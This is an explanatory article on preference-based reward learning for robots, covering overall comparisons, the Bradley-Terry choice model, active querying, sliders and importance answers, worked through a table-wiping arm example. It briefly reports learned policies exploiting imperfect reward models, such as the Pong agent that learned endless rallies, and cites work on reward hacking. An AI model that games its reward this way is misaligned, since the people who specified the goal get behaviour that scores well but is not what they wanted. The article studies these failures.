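# Teaching robots through feedback on specific properties of their behaviour

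## How does a robot learn from people's judgements of its behaviour?

In preference-based reward learning, people judge recorded behaviour and a program works out from their judgements what the robot should aim for. Usually, a person watches two recordings and picks the better one. Nobody has to write the goal as a formula or steer the robot through the task by hand. Since at least 2018, researchers have also tried asking which property of the behaviour decided the choice, why the person made it, or what the robot should do more or less of.

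Suppose a robot arm wipes a kitchen table with a sponge while a camera films it and a sensor in its wrist measures how hard the sponge presses. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of situations and actions in all or part of one attempt at wiping. The policy is the learned rule by which the arm chooses each action from its sensor readings. Training changes the policy, which in turn changes the trajectories.

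People decide which changes count as improvements, and they care about more than a clean table. The arm can remove the spill and still scratch the varnish, take four minutes, or wave the sponge over the fruit bowl between strokes. Properties are aspects of the behaviour that a person can name, such as force, speed and unnecessary motion. A feature measures a property with a number computed from a trajectory, such as peak force in newtons. A weight sets how much a feature counts relative to the others. A reward model is a function trained to score trajectories in line with people's judgements. Some reward models compute the score from features and weights, while others compute it directly from video or sensor readings.

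### From two recordings to a policy

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the standard method the form that much later work follows. At the table it would go like this:

1. The arm wipes the table many times under its current policy. The program picks two of the resulting trajectories and plays them to a person.
2. The person says which is better as a whole, and the program stores the pair with the answer. This judgement is an overall comparison.
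3. A fitting procedure adjusts the reward model so that it scores the chosen trajectories above the rejected ones.
4. Reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, changes the policy so that its trajectories earn higher scores from the reward model. The new policy produces new trajectories, and the loop starts again.

Christiano and colleagues ran this loop on simulated robots and Atari video games. Their clips lasted one to two seconds, and the contractors who judged them took three to five seconds on average to answer. A contractor could also call two clips equally good, or say they were impossible to compare, in which case the program dropped the pair.

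The reward model saves labour. Trial and error can take hundreds or thousands of hours of behaviour, more than anyone would watch, so people judge less than 1 percent of it and the model grades all of it. Repeating the loop also matters. When the team collected every comparison at the start, the reward model captured only part of what people wanted, and the policy learned behaviour that scored well but wasn't what they wanted. In the game of Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which produced endless rallies.

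Trial and error is slow and laborious on a physical robot arm, because every attempt takes real time and someone has to set up the task again. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) train on stored attempts because they consider algorithms that need new attempts after each update too wasteful for real robots.

### From a choice to a score

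Much of the work on robots uses the simplest reward available, a weighted sum:

R(trajectory) = w₁Φ₁ + w₂Φ₂ + … + wₙΦₙ

Each Φ is a feature of the whole trajectory and each w is its weight. An expert usually supplies the features, as Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, point out, so only the weights remain to be learned. Here are two wipes of the table, with invented numbers:

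| Feature | Weight | Trajectory A | Trajectory B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spill removed (percent) | +0.10 | 90 | 95 |
| Peak force (newtons) | −0.15 | 10 | 20 |
| Duration (seconds) | −0.05 | 30 | 20 |
| Reward | | 6.0 | 5.5 |

Trajectory A earns 9.0 − 1.5 − 1.5 = 6.0, and trajectory B earns 9.5 − 3.0 − 1.0 = 5.5. B leaves the table cleaner and finishes sooner, but it loses more on force than it gains on the other two. (A weight depends on the unit of its feature. Measure duration in minutes and −0.05 becomes −3, so the raw sizes of two weights don't show which property matters more.)

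Would a person with these weights always choose A? Probably not, because people hesitate and make mistakes, and the usual model of their choices therefore deals in probabilities. It comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 for paired comparisons in general:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in reward, an S-shaped curve that lies between 0 and 1 and equals one half when the two rewards are equal. For the two wipes the difference is 0.5, e^−0.5 is about 0.61, and the probability of choosing A is 1/1.61, or 62 percent. If B had pressed with 30 newtons, its reward would have been 4.0, the difference 2, and the probability of choosing A 88 percent. Adding 100 points to every trajectory's reward would not change the predictions, because they depend only on the difference.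 Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

People differ in how reliably they pick the option they would score higher. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) accounts for this by multiplying the rewards by a rationality coefficient, which is high for a person who rarely errs. With a coefficient of 4, the 62 percent prediction above becomes 88 percent. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random, so no prediction can exceed 95 percent, however large the gap in rewards. That limit seems right for contractors who have already judged hundreds of clips.

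Fitting the reward model means making the recorded choices as probable as possible. Suppose the person picks B, which the model had given a probability of 38 percent. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, 0.97. If the person had picked A, it would have been only 0.47. The fitting procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the total penalty over all the stored choices. It can make B more probable by giving less weight to force, or more weight to slowness or cleanliness, but this one choice doesn't show which change is right. The same formula and penalty also work when a deep neural network replaces the weighted sum. The procedure then adjusts the network's internal parameters, and nobody has to define features in advance.

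### Why comparisons caught on

Teaching a robot by demonstration works badly when the robot is hard to steer, as an arm with seven joints is. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, give this as a reason for preferring comparisons, and add that people struggle to say how much numerical reward a movement deserves. Even a skilled demonstration can mislead, because people may not want the robot to behave as they do. Basu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of theirs on self-driving cars, in which people thought they wanted a car that drove as they did but actually preferred a more defensive one.

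Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to be consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them, especially for simulated robots. A person may give a wipe 7 out of 10 in the morning and the same wipe 5 after lunch, having seen better ones in between. Asking which of two wipes is better avoids this problem because the person doesn't have to place either one on a scale.

Researchers had been training systems on human rankings for some years before 2017, mostly on small problems. Two papers that year extended the approach in different ways. Sadigh and colleagues described the reward with a small set of weights and focused on choosing informative questions. Each possible combination of weights is a point in a space. If a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B and makes no mistakes, their answer rules out every point at which B would have scored higher, leaving only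 points on one side of a flat boundary. The program generates each new pair of trajectories so that the answer should rule out as much of the space as possible, a strategy known as active querying. In simulated driving, it converged on the right reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions.

Christiano and colleagues scaled up learning from human comparisons by using deep networks. With 700 comparisons per task, they nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with access to the true reward on a set of simulated robotics tasks. They also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to give. The backflip is perhaps the better demonstration of the method's value, because nobody had a formula for a good one. Others later applied the method to large language models.

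Comparisons give a robot little information. Each answer carries at most one bit, as Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, whereas a demonstration contains an action for every moment of the task. Active querying helps, but it can also produce questions that people can't answer. Their example is an autonomous car that asks its owner whether to merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. They choose questions that are easy for a person to answer as well as informative. *SENIOR* (2025) describes a method that aims to make comparisons easier by selecting pairs of clips with clearly different motion, and reports trials on six simulated and four real manipulation tasks.

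Another remedy is to collect a more detailed judgement. Wilde and colleagues gave people a slider to show how strongly they preferred one trajectory over another. Bıyık's *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) also covers rankings of several trajectories and labels such as "bad" or "good". With all of these, people still judge each trajectory as a whole. A slider pushed far towards trajectory A shows that the person strongly preferred A, but not whether the force was the reason.

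Comparison is now one of several approaches. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, sort 114 robot reward models that draw on large pretrained networks into five families. Some models estimate whether the task is finished, some estimate how far along it is, and some judge which of two executions is better. Comparisons are also used in general-purpose models meant to judge many tasks. *Robometer* (2026) compares two complete videos, and on pairs of differing quality its accuracy was on average 27 percent higher than that of a general vision-language model that saw only the last frame of each. In the kitchen table example, the last frame would show whether the spill was gone but not how the arm removed it.

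### Recognising a property and weighting it

Suppose the owner of the table wants the arm to be gentler with the varnish. The robot then has to learn two things: how much force a given trajectory involves, and how much gentleness matters compared with a cleaner table or a quicker finish. The weighted sum represents these separately, the first in its features and the second in its weights.

A robot has to recognise a property of its behaviour and give it the right weight, and it can fail at either one alone. An arm with a perfect force sensor that gives force zero weight will scratch the table. So will an arm that gives gentleness a heavy weight but mistakes slow wipes for gentle ones. When a deep network learns only from overall comparisons, it has to learn both recognition and weighting from the same comparisons, and there need not be a part of the network that corresponds to either.

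Judges also can't see some properties of a robot's behaviour. The standard simulated tasks that Christiano and colleagues used penalised large torques, the twisting forces at a robot's joints. The team removed this penalty because a person watching a video can't see torque.

Four richer kinds of feedback help with these two problems to different degrees. One is the importance answer, in which a person says which property was most responsible for their preference, such as "I chose A, and force mattered most." Basu and colleagues asked people after each comparison to choose this property from the features already in the reward. Since the program could already compute every feature, the answers taught it only how to weight them.

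A stated reason is a tag or short sentence attached to a preference, such as "I prefer A because it doesn't scrape the varnish." Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, offer tags such as "safe clearance" and "smoothness" for a robot that drives around obstacles. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, use sentences like "because it avoids collisions". Like an importance answer, a reason mainly shows which properties deserve weight. It can also help the robot recognise those properties if the reward model is a network that has to connect the words with what happened in the trajectory.

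In a property-level comparison, a person judges which of two trajectories is better on one named property, as in "A pressed more gently than B." Torne and colleagues let people name the properties themselves and judge each pair on several of them. These comparisons are good for teaching a robot to recognise a property. Enough of them can teach a network to rank wiping motions from rough to gentle, provided that the people judging could tell the difference. They don't show whether gentleness is worth ten extra seconds, because a person can call A gentler and B faster without choosing between them.

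In a directional request, such as "Press more gently", a person asks for more or less of a property than the robot has just shown. Hwang and colleagues describe earlier work that linked trajectories to phrases like "move farther from the stove". Phrases paired with examples of the change they describe can train a robot to recognise the property. But when the table's owner makes a directional request, it is mostly about weighting. It implies that the current policy gives gentleness too little weight, and it doesn't help an arm that can't yet tell a gentle wipe from a rough one. It also doesn't specify how much to change, since the owner may want five newtons less force or fifteen.

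## What does an overall comparison leave the robot not knowing?

Richer feedback takes people more effort to give than picking the better of two recordings. Whether it is worth that effort depends on how much the robot fails to learn from those choices alone.

### One bit at most

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Such an answer halves the number of remaining possibilities. Suppose a robot has to find the weights of five properties, and each weight can take one of eight values. There are 8⁵ = 32,768 = 2¹⁵ possible combinations, so the robot needs at least 15 overall comparisons, even if each one splits the remaining combinations in half and the person never makes a mistake.

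Real answers carry less than a bit. An answer that the robot could have predicted adds little, and so does an answer from someone who could easily have chosen the other way. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, combine the two effects:

information gained = robot's uncertainty about the answer − person's own uncertainty when answering

If the robot considers A and B equally likely to win, the first term is 1 bit. If the person has only a weak preference and picks their favourite 62 percent of the time, as with the two wipes that earned 6.0 and 5.5, the second term is 0.96 bits, so the answer provides 0.04 bits of information. If the person picks their favourite 88 percent of the time, the answer provides 0.47 bits.

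Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) point out in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* that people also have to watch both trajectories to give this one answer. If each trajectory is a two-minute wipe, a person watches four minutes of video to provide at most one bit of information.

### Seven newtons against half a metre

Here are two pairs of wipes. All four remove the spill in the same time, but they differ in peak force and in the length of the sponge's path, a feature used to measure unnecessary motion.

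| | Trajectory A | Trajectory B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 12 N, 0.9 m | 5 N, 1.4 m |
| Pair 2 | 12 N, 1.4 m | 5 N, 0.9 m |

In pair 1, the owner of the table prefers B. Suppose each newton subtracts *a* points from the reward and each metre of path subtracts *b* points. B presses with 7 N less but travels 0.5 m further, so the owner's choice implies that 7*a* is greater than 0.5*b*. The robot therefore learns only that one newton lowers the reward more than about 7 cm of path does.

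This leaves a wide range. An owner who would accept up to 8 cm of extra path to avoid a newton would choose B, and so would an owner who would accept up to 2 m. But they would disagree about a trajectory C that goes over the spill many times with a very light touch, using 2 N over 2.9 m. Compared with B, C saves 3 N and adds 1.5 m, or 50 cm per newton. That is too much extra path for the first owner but not for the second, and the robot can't tell from pair 1 which owner it has.

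In pair 2 the owner prefers B again, and this time the robot learns nothing about the trade-off. B is both gentler and shorter, so anyone who dislikes force and extra motion even slightly would choose it. (An importance answer would help with both pairs, because the owner would also say which of the two differences counted for more.)

Pairs like the second, where one trajectory beats the other on both properties, make up half of all random pairs if the properties vary independently and there are no ties. With five properties, one trajectory wins on all five in only one pair out of 16. In the other 15, the person has to weigh some properties against others, which causes a different problem.

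### When the properties disagree

Torne and colleagues had a robot move a piece of toast from a tray to a plate, ideally with a spatula. In one kind of attempt, the robot picks up the toast with its gripper fingers, which is unhygienic. In another, it uses the spatula but drops the toast. The team found that people had difficulty choosing which of two such attempts was better overall, and concluded that their answers were noisy.

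A person comparing two attempts overall has to decide what to judge them by, and may decide differently next time. Suppose one attempt is more hygienic but drops the toast. If half of the answers are based on hygiene and half on the dropped toast, the attempts win equally often, and the reward model fits the answers best by giving both the same score. Everyone may agree on both facts, but the robot doesn't learn either from their answers.

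Inconsistent answers can seriously impair a robot's learning. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites earlier findings that a policy can become much worse when only 10 percent of the answers are wrong. It also gives a disagreement rate of around 25 percent among human judges, but this comes from research on language models and may not hold for robots.

People are also unreliable when two trajectories look too much alike. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to place clips far apart if people can clearly say which they prefer, then uses it to choose clearer pairs. The method did better than its competitors with both simulated imperfect judges and real people. Choosing clearer pairs works well for lookalike trajectories but less well for the toast problem, because a program that avoids unclear pairs never learns how the person weighs hygiene against a dropped slice.

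### Which moment, and which cue?

A person judges a whole trajectory or clip, but many training methods need a score for each moment in it, so that the policy can repeat the good actions and drop the bad ones. Working out these scores is known as credit assignment. Suppose the owner prefers wipe B to wipe A, and the reward model gives B a total of 3 points and A a total of 1. Here are three ways to divide B's points among its stages:

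| Stage of wipe B | Scoring 1 | Scoring 2 | Scoring 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach for the spill | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Wipe | 3 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Lift the sponge | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Return to rest | 0 | 0.75 | 3 |

All three scorings predict the owner's choice with the same probability, 88 percent, because the prediction depends only on the totals. But a policy that learns from scoring 1 will improve its wiping, while one that learns from scoring 3 will improve how it puts its arm away.

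Both bad scorings resemble what researchers have found in practice. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined a standard reward model on the simulated box-close task and found that its scores within each clip were almost flat. Its explanation is that training only requires the preferred clip to score slightly higher in total, so most moments drift towards an average score. Torne and colleagues show the opposite error in one attempt at setting a table. Their reward model trained on overall comparisons produced a large spike in scores near the end, when the robot wasn't completing any major part of the task.

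A reward model can rank trajectories very well and still train a robot poorly. *Event2Reward* (2026) reports a model that scored the successful attempt above the failed one in 95 percent of pairs, averaged over ten tasks, but notes that this accuracy doesn't ensure a useful reward at each moment.

Shorter clips make it easier to tell which moment affected a person's choice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) recommends them for that purpose, although its own experiments use full trajectories. But short clips can be hard to compare when they come from different stages of a task, as Torne and colleagues observe. One may show the arm reaching for the sponge while the other shows it scrubbing. People also seem to judge a clip partly by what is likely to happen next. Knox and colleagues found that people's choices depend less on the reward collected within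 a clip than on how far its actions fall short of the best ones available. If an arm has wiped well for two seconds but is now swinging towards the fruit bowl, people may judge the clip worse because of a collision it doesn't show.

Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) argue in *PAWS* that much of the difficulty in learning from overall comparisons comes from training a model on whole segments and then using it to score single moments. Their method instead scores whole segments and gives every action in a segment the same importance when it updates the policy. It outperformed established methods on simulated arms and walking robots. The comparisons in these experiments came from a program with access to expert measures of quality, so they didn't include real people's hesitations and changes of mind.

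The robot also doesn't learn why the person made the choice. Suppose the owner always prefers the gentler wipe, and the technician who recorded the wipes happened to fit a yellow sponge whenever the arm was on its gentle setting. A reward model that works from video can predict all the owner's answers from the sponge's colour alone. Thousands more comparisons of the same kind won't correct this. The robot needs a pair in which a rough wipe uses the yellow sponge, and nobody will think to record one unless they suspect the problem.

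The yellow sponge is a spurious cue. A weighted sum of force, path length and duration cannot pick up this cue because it has no feature for colour, but it can still fail to separate gentleness from slowness if the gentle wipes were always slow. Hwang and colleagues collect stated reasons partly to prevent such mistakes.

### What overall comparisons do well

Overall comparisons still have strengths that some richer feedback lacks, such as taking less time per pair of videos. Torne and colleagues found that an overall answer took about 1.85 times as long as an answer about a single property, because someone judging several properties watches the videos only once for all of them. But their annotators gave about five single-property answers per pair in the toast task, so by that figure an overall comparison takes less than half as long per pair.

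Overall comparisons also limit the possible trade-offs between properties, which property-level comparisons leave open. The owner's overall choice in pair 1 gave a bound of 7 cm per newton, though a loose one.

The same goes for properties that interact. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) gives the example of a person who prefers fast robots to slow ones and silent robots to talkative ones, but strongly dislikes a robot that is both fast and silent, because it might startle them. Separate judgements on speed and noise would favour the fast, silent robot. An overall comparison that includes that robot would reveal this dislike, but a weighted sum of speed and silence couldn't represent it. The reward would need an extra feature for the combination, or a neural network.

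Comparisons also do well against some other simple kinds of feedback. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that, when rewards are weighted sums of features, comparisons can narrow down the weights further than emergency stops or corrections can. When a person stops a robot, it learns only about features of the trajectory it was following, whereas a comparison includes a second trajectory that can have quite different features.

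Perhaps the greatest strength of an overall comparison is that nobody has to list the properties in advance. In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) asked evaluators at seven universities to compare general-purpose policies on robot arms of the same design. Each evaluator chose a task and ran two policies one after the other without knowing which was which. They gave each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, said which they preferred, and explained why in writing. The evaluators decided for themselves what to base their preference on.

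In 11 percent of these comparisons, the preference didn't agree with the scores. Either the scores were tied and the evaluator still preferred one policy, or the evaluator preferred the policy with the lower score. The written comments on some of the ties show what the scores didn't measure. One evaluator watched two policies almost solve a task and preferred the one with "more decisive motions with less corrective behavior". Another preferred a policy that moved a computer mouse on the first try over one that dropped it and had to pick it up again before finishing. A third faulted a policy that kept grabbing at a cup after putting it on the table.

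No one had asked these evaluators about decisiveness or needless grabbing, and a fixed list of properties might well have omitted both. The preferences alone would not have revealed them either. The evaluators' comments did, because they explained why they had preferred one policy over another. Not knowing the reasons would have mattered less to Atreya and colleagues than it would in teaching, because their main aim was to rank seven policies, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

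### Getting more from each comparison

Researchers have found several ways to get more information from people without asking them to name a property. One is to choose better pairs. After pair 1, the robot could ask the owner to compare B with C, and the answer would show whether a newton matters more or less to the owner than 50 cm of path. Another well-chosen pair could narrow the remaining range further.

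Sadigh and colleagues chose the pair of trajectories for which the person's answer should rule out the largest share of the possible weights. Bıyık and colleagues proved in 2019 that two identical trajectories get the highest possible score under this rule. The person picks each one with a probability of one half whatever their weights are, so the answer reveals nothing about the weights, but the formula still counts half of the possibilities as removed. The method had worked in practice only because the search usually found a different, more useful pair.

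Subtracting the person's uncertainty fixes this. When the two trajectories are identical, the robot and the person each have one bit of uncertainty about the answer, so the expected gain is zero. In simulations, the robot learned faster with the corrected rule, and people who tried it with a real robot found its questions easier. The rule also lets the robot stop asking when no remaining question is worth the person's time. Even so, *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* describes the number of questions as unacceptable for people with paralysis, who tire quickly.

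Another way is to ask for a ranking. Four trajectories can be put in 24 orders, so ranking them can give up to 4.6 bits, which is more than one bit per trajectory watched, compared with at most half a bit per trajectory for a comparison of two. The usual model treats the ranking as a series of choices, in which the person picks the best of the four, then the best of the remaining three, and so on.

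Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving through Interaction*, noticed a problem with choosing trajectories only for how informative they are. The most informative trajectories are those the robot currently rates as equal, and as its estimate improves, these tend to be mediocre. The person keeps seeing mediocre behaviour and concludes that the robot isn't learning. The team's algorithm instead samples trajectories from a region the person has ranked highly and shows a few that are clearly different from one another.

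The new algorithm was tested on simulated users, who ranked four trajectories in each of 30 rounds. The measure was alignment, which compares the direction of the learned weights with that of the true ones and equals 1 for a perfect match. With four features, the purely informative questions averaged 0.93 over the 30 rounds, against 0.88 for the new algorithm. With 32 features, they averaged 0.37, against 0.52 for the new algorithm. Both scores with 32 features are low, which shows how quickly the task gets harder as the number of weights grows. The survey by Liang and colleagues covers newer methods, including ranked lists and varied questions that stop once the reward has stabilised.

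The slider that Wilde and colleagues introduced in 2021 gets more information from each pair. In their basic model, the slider's distance from the middle is proportional to the difference in reward until the slider reaches its end. Suppose the owner moves it halfway towards B for pair 1 and three quarters of the way for pair 2. The difference in reward is 7*a* − 0.5*b* in pair 1 and 7*a* + 0.5*b* in pair 2, and the second must be one and a half times the first, so a newton is worth 36 cm of path. With plain choices, pair 1 gave only a lower limit on this value and pair 2 gave no information about the trade-off. Two slider positions give the exact value if the owner places the slider exactly. Because nobody does, the full model allows for random error.

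The team compared the slider with a three-way choice between A, B and "about equal". In a driving simulation with ten features, the alignment after 20 questions was 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 with the three-way choice when the program chose informative pairs, and 0.75 and 0.64 when it chose pairs at random. The team also ran two studies, with 18 and 14 people, in which a robot served a drink. After ten questions, the rewards learned from the slider better predicted people's answers to new questions. But people didn't like the resulting trajectories significantly more, and they found the slider slightly harder to use than the three-way choice.

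The robot also receives a zero whenever the owner has no preference, whatever the reason. The owner may have left the slider in the middle because two wipes looked the same, or because one was much gentler and the other much shorter.

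## What does the robot learn by asking which property mattered?

Basu and colleagues had people compare pairs of trajectories in a driving simulator. After each overall comparison, they also asked which feature was "most responsible for the difference in your preference."

### How the program interprets the answer

The program needs a rule that connects the answer to the weights. For each property, it multiplies the weight by the difference between the two trajectories on that feature and ignores the sign. The result is the number of points that the property contributed to the gap in reward, in either direction. Basu and colleagues assume that people usually name the property with the largest contribution but sometimes err:

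P(person names property f) = e^(β·|w_f·ΔΦ_f|) / Σᵢ e^(β·|wᵢ·ΔΦᵢ|)

Here ΔΦ is the difference on a feature, and β is a rationality coefficient for this question, separate from the one for choices. (The paper first prints this formula with the absolute value around the difference alone. A heavily penalised property such as force would then be the least likely answer. Its later formula for estimating β takes the absolute value of the whole product, as here.)

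Wipe A earned 6.0 points and wipe B earned 5.5. A scored 1.5 points higher than B on force because it pressed less hard, but 0.5 lower on cleanliness and 0.5 lower on duration. With β at 1, the owner has a 58 percent chance of naming force and a 21 percent chance of naming each of the other two properties. With β at 2.5, the value in the team's noisy simulations, the chance rises to 86 percent for force and falls to 7 percent for each of the others.

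When an owner says which property mattered, the answer applies only to the two trajectories being compared and doesn't rank the owner's concerns in general. For example, an owner who cares most about protecting the varnish won't name force if the robot pressed equally hard in both wipes.

### Pairs 1 and 2 again

In pair 1, wipe B pressed with 7 N less than A but travelled half a metre further. In pair 2, it pressed with 7 N less and travelled half a metre less. The owner preferred B both times. If the owner never makes a mistake, this is what the robot can conclude about the value of a newton, measured in centimetres of path:

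| | From the choice of B | From the answer "force" | From the answer "motion" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | More than 7 cm | Nothing new | Can't occur |
| Pair 2 | Nothing | More than 7 cm | Less than 7 cm |

In pair 1, the robot could have worked out from the choice which property mattered. In pair 2, B has two advantages, and the robot can learn which was worth more only from the importance answer.

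The same reasoning works for any number of properties. If the preferred trajectory is better on only one property, that property must have outweighed all the others combined, but if it is better on several, the robot can't tell from the choice alone which of them counted most. Asking which property mattered therefore helps most when the preferred trajectory is better on most or all properties, because the robot learns least from an overall comparison in those cases.

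Asking which property mattered can also give the robot more information than asking for an overall comparison. A choice among seven properties gives up to log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits, although real answers to either question give less than the maximum. With only two properties, as in the kitchen table example, the limit is one bit, the same as for an overall comparison.

### When people make mistakes

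Since people err, the program doesn't rule out any weights completely. It keeps a probability for every candidate set of weights and updates them all after each answer, following Bayes' rule:

new probability of w ∝ old probability of w × P(choice given w) × P(property named given w)

The sign ∝ means that the program rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the robot has narrowed its owner down to two equally likely types. For the first type, 7 N of force is worth 2 points and half a metre of path is worth 0.5 points. For the second, these values are reversed. Both rationality coefficients are 1. In pair 2, either type would choose B 92 percent of the time, so that choice leaves the two types equally likely. But the first type would name force 82 percent of the time and the second only 18 percent, so the answer "force" raises the probability of the first type to 82 percent.

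In pair 1, the choice of B alone raises it to 82 percent, and the answer "force" then raises it to 95 percent. The answer helps because it is a second measurement of the same thing, and either measurement can be wrong. If people never made mistakes, the answer would have added nothing.

That 95 percent is probably too high. The update multiplies the two probabilities because Basu and colleagues treat the two answers as independent once the weights are fixed. But an owner who didn't notice how hard A was pressing could easily get both answers wrong for the same reason.

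The independence assumption also allows the owner to name a property that counted against their choice. Suppose wipe B gains 1 point on cleanliness and 1 on duration but loses 1.5 on force. B wins by half a point, but force made the largest single contribution, so the model predicts that the owner will choose B and say "force". Many people would take the question to mean "Why did you choose B?" and say "cleanliness". The robot would then wrongly conclude that cleanliness contributed more than force. Basu and colleagues mention an alternative in which only properties that favoured the chosen trajectory are likely answers. It seems closer to how people talk, but they didn't test it.

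### Choosing which pairs to show

The program chooses pairs by expected volume removed, the rule that Sadigh and colleagues used for overall comparisons. For each possible answer about a pair, it calculates how much of the total probability the update would remove before rescaling. It then averages these amounts, weighting each by how likely the answer is, and shows the pair with the highest average. With seven properties there are 14 possible answers, because each answer combines one of the two trajectories with one property.

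Bıyık and colleagues found that this rule gives its top score to identical trajectories, and the importance question makes this flaw worse. All 14 answers are equally likely for such a pair, so the formula counts 13/14 of the volume, or 93 percent, as removed. With two properties and the two types of owner above, an identical pair would score 75 percent and pair 2 only 57 percent.

Basu and colleagues avoided the worst of this by choosing from a fixed pool of 7,000 pairs. They generated the pool from 40 traffic scenes and 19 reward functions, after discarding implausible functions such as those that rewarded crashing. Each trajectory was the best possible drive under one of the functions, so people comparing two trajectories were in effect comparing two driving styles.

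### Simulated drivers

The reward for driving had seven features: closeness to the centre of the lane, distance from the edge of the road, alignment with the road, distance from other cars, speed, keeping to the right-hand lane and not reversing. The team simulated 20 people, each with their own set of true weights for these features, and let the program ask up to 40 questions. One version of the program asked only for overall comparisons, and the other also asked which property mattered.

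When the simulated people never made mistakes, the combined question did better on all four measures. The program assigned a higher probability to the true weights and to weights close to them. Its best guess at the weights pointed closer to the true direction, although the evidence for this difference was the weakest of the four. A car that drove by the learned weights also lost less of the true reward.

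The advantage remained when the simulated people made mistakes. But these simulations don't isolate the effect of the importance answers, because the team also varied how reliable people's overall choices were between methods, based on a small pilot study with real users. A further simulation tested the effect more directly by keeping the choices perfect and varying only how well people named the property. The results ranged from about the level of comparisons alone, when the named property was random, to the level of the error-free simulation.

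### Real drivers

Ten students then taught the simulated car by answering 20 questions under each method. The program learned two reward functions from each student. In ten new traffic scenes, it showed the student the best trajectory under each function. The students chose the trajectory from the combined method 74 percent of the time. They also rated it higher for matching what they wanted, for matching what they expected, as a ride they would like to take, and as a combination of safety and efficiency.

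That is a clear win, but the 100 choices amount to only ten independent comparisons of the methods, because each student's ten choices all compared the same two reward functions. The students were also experienced drivers and comfortable with questions about features. Questions about "alignment with the road" may work less well with a car's passengers.

Students got the same number of questions under both methods, but under the combined method they gave up to 20 importance answers in addition to their 20 choices. The team didn't match the methods on time either, so the study doesn't show whether the students would have done as well by spending the extra effort on more comparisons. An importance answer requires no further video, so the extra question is probably worth its time, though the experiment didn't measure this.

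### More consistent choices

Surprisingly, people in the pilot study chose between trajectories more reliably when they also named a property. The team estimated a rationality coefficient for their overall choices of 5.65 in that case, and of 1.6 when they only compared trajectories. For two trajectories half a point apart, a person with the higher coefficient picks the better one 94 percent of the time, and a person with the lower coefficient 69 percent.

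Having to name a property might make people look more carefully. The pilot users agreed that the extra question improved their ability to compare, with an average rating of 6.0 out of 7. But the two methods also showed people different pairs. The combined method selected pairs with small differences in only a few features, which Basu and colleagues suggest may have been easier to judge.

The small differences may also have inflated the second coefficient, because it measures accuracy relative to the gap in reward. Someone who is right 80 percent of the time has a coefficient of 1.6 when the gap is 0.87 points and 5.65 when it is 0.25 points. So the two coefficients could differ substantially even if people made mistakes equally often.

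In some of their simulations, Bıyık and colleagues made the program favour simpler pairs by giving a smaller penalty to those in which one feature differed much more than all the others. They expected people to find such pairs easier to interpret. Using the same pairs for both methods would separate the effect of easier pairs from that of the extra question, but Basu and colleagues let each method choose its own pairs.

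### When the person doesn't know

Basu and colleagues let people skip the question of which property mattered when none stood out, and the program then learned from the choice alone. They assumed that people skip when the model gives all seven properties nearly the same probability, which in practice meant about 8 to 21 percent each.

A simulation tested this 100 times with one set of true weights. After 40 questions, a program that forced an answer gave a total probability of 0.6 to weights close to the true ones. This rose to at least 0.8 when the simulated people could skip questions, which suggests that a forced guess is worse than no answer.

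Next they told the program in advance when people would skip, so that it could avoid wasting questions. The probability instead fell to 0.23, about as low as with no importance answers. They suspected that the volume-removal rule works poorly with this model of skipping, but they didn't try the information-gain rule that Bıyık and colleagues later proposed. They also tested only one set of true weights, so it is hard to know how general the result is.

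### Naming the property before the comparison

The robot can also tell the person which property to look at. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) starts with a robot that has learned from demonstrations. Someone showing a robot arm how to carry coffee may keep it well away from the laptop but pay little attention to its distance from people. The robot detects which properties the demonstrations left unclear and chooses pairs that differ on them. It introduces each pair by saying it is "uncertain about how to handle" a property, such as the distance to the human, and asking the person to focus on that property.

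Twelve people tried this in simulation, answering ten questions per task with and without the explanation. With the explanation, the robot learned a significantly better reward, and people found the questions easier and the workload lower. The researchers supplied the correct diagnosis of which property was unclear, so the study doesn't show what happens when the robot directs people to the wrong one. They also gave participants four objectives to work towards, which provided a true reward to compare with the learned one.

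What the robot learns depends on whether it names the property before or after the owner chooses. Suppose the robot says "Look only at force" before showing pair 1. The owner picks B because it is gentler and ignores the extra path, so the robot doesn't learn that a newton of force matters more to the owner than 7 cm of path. If the robot asks about force after the choice, the owner has already weighed force against path length, so the robot still learns this.

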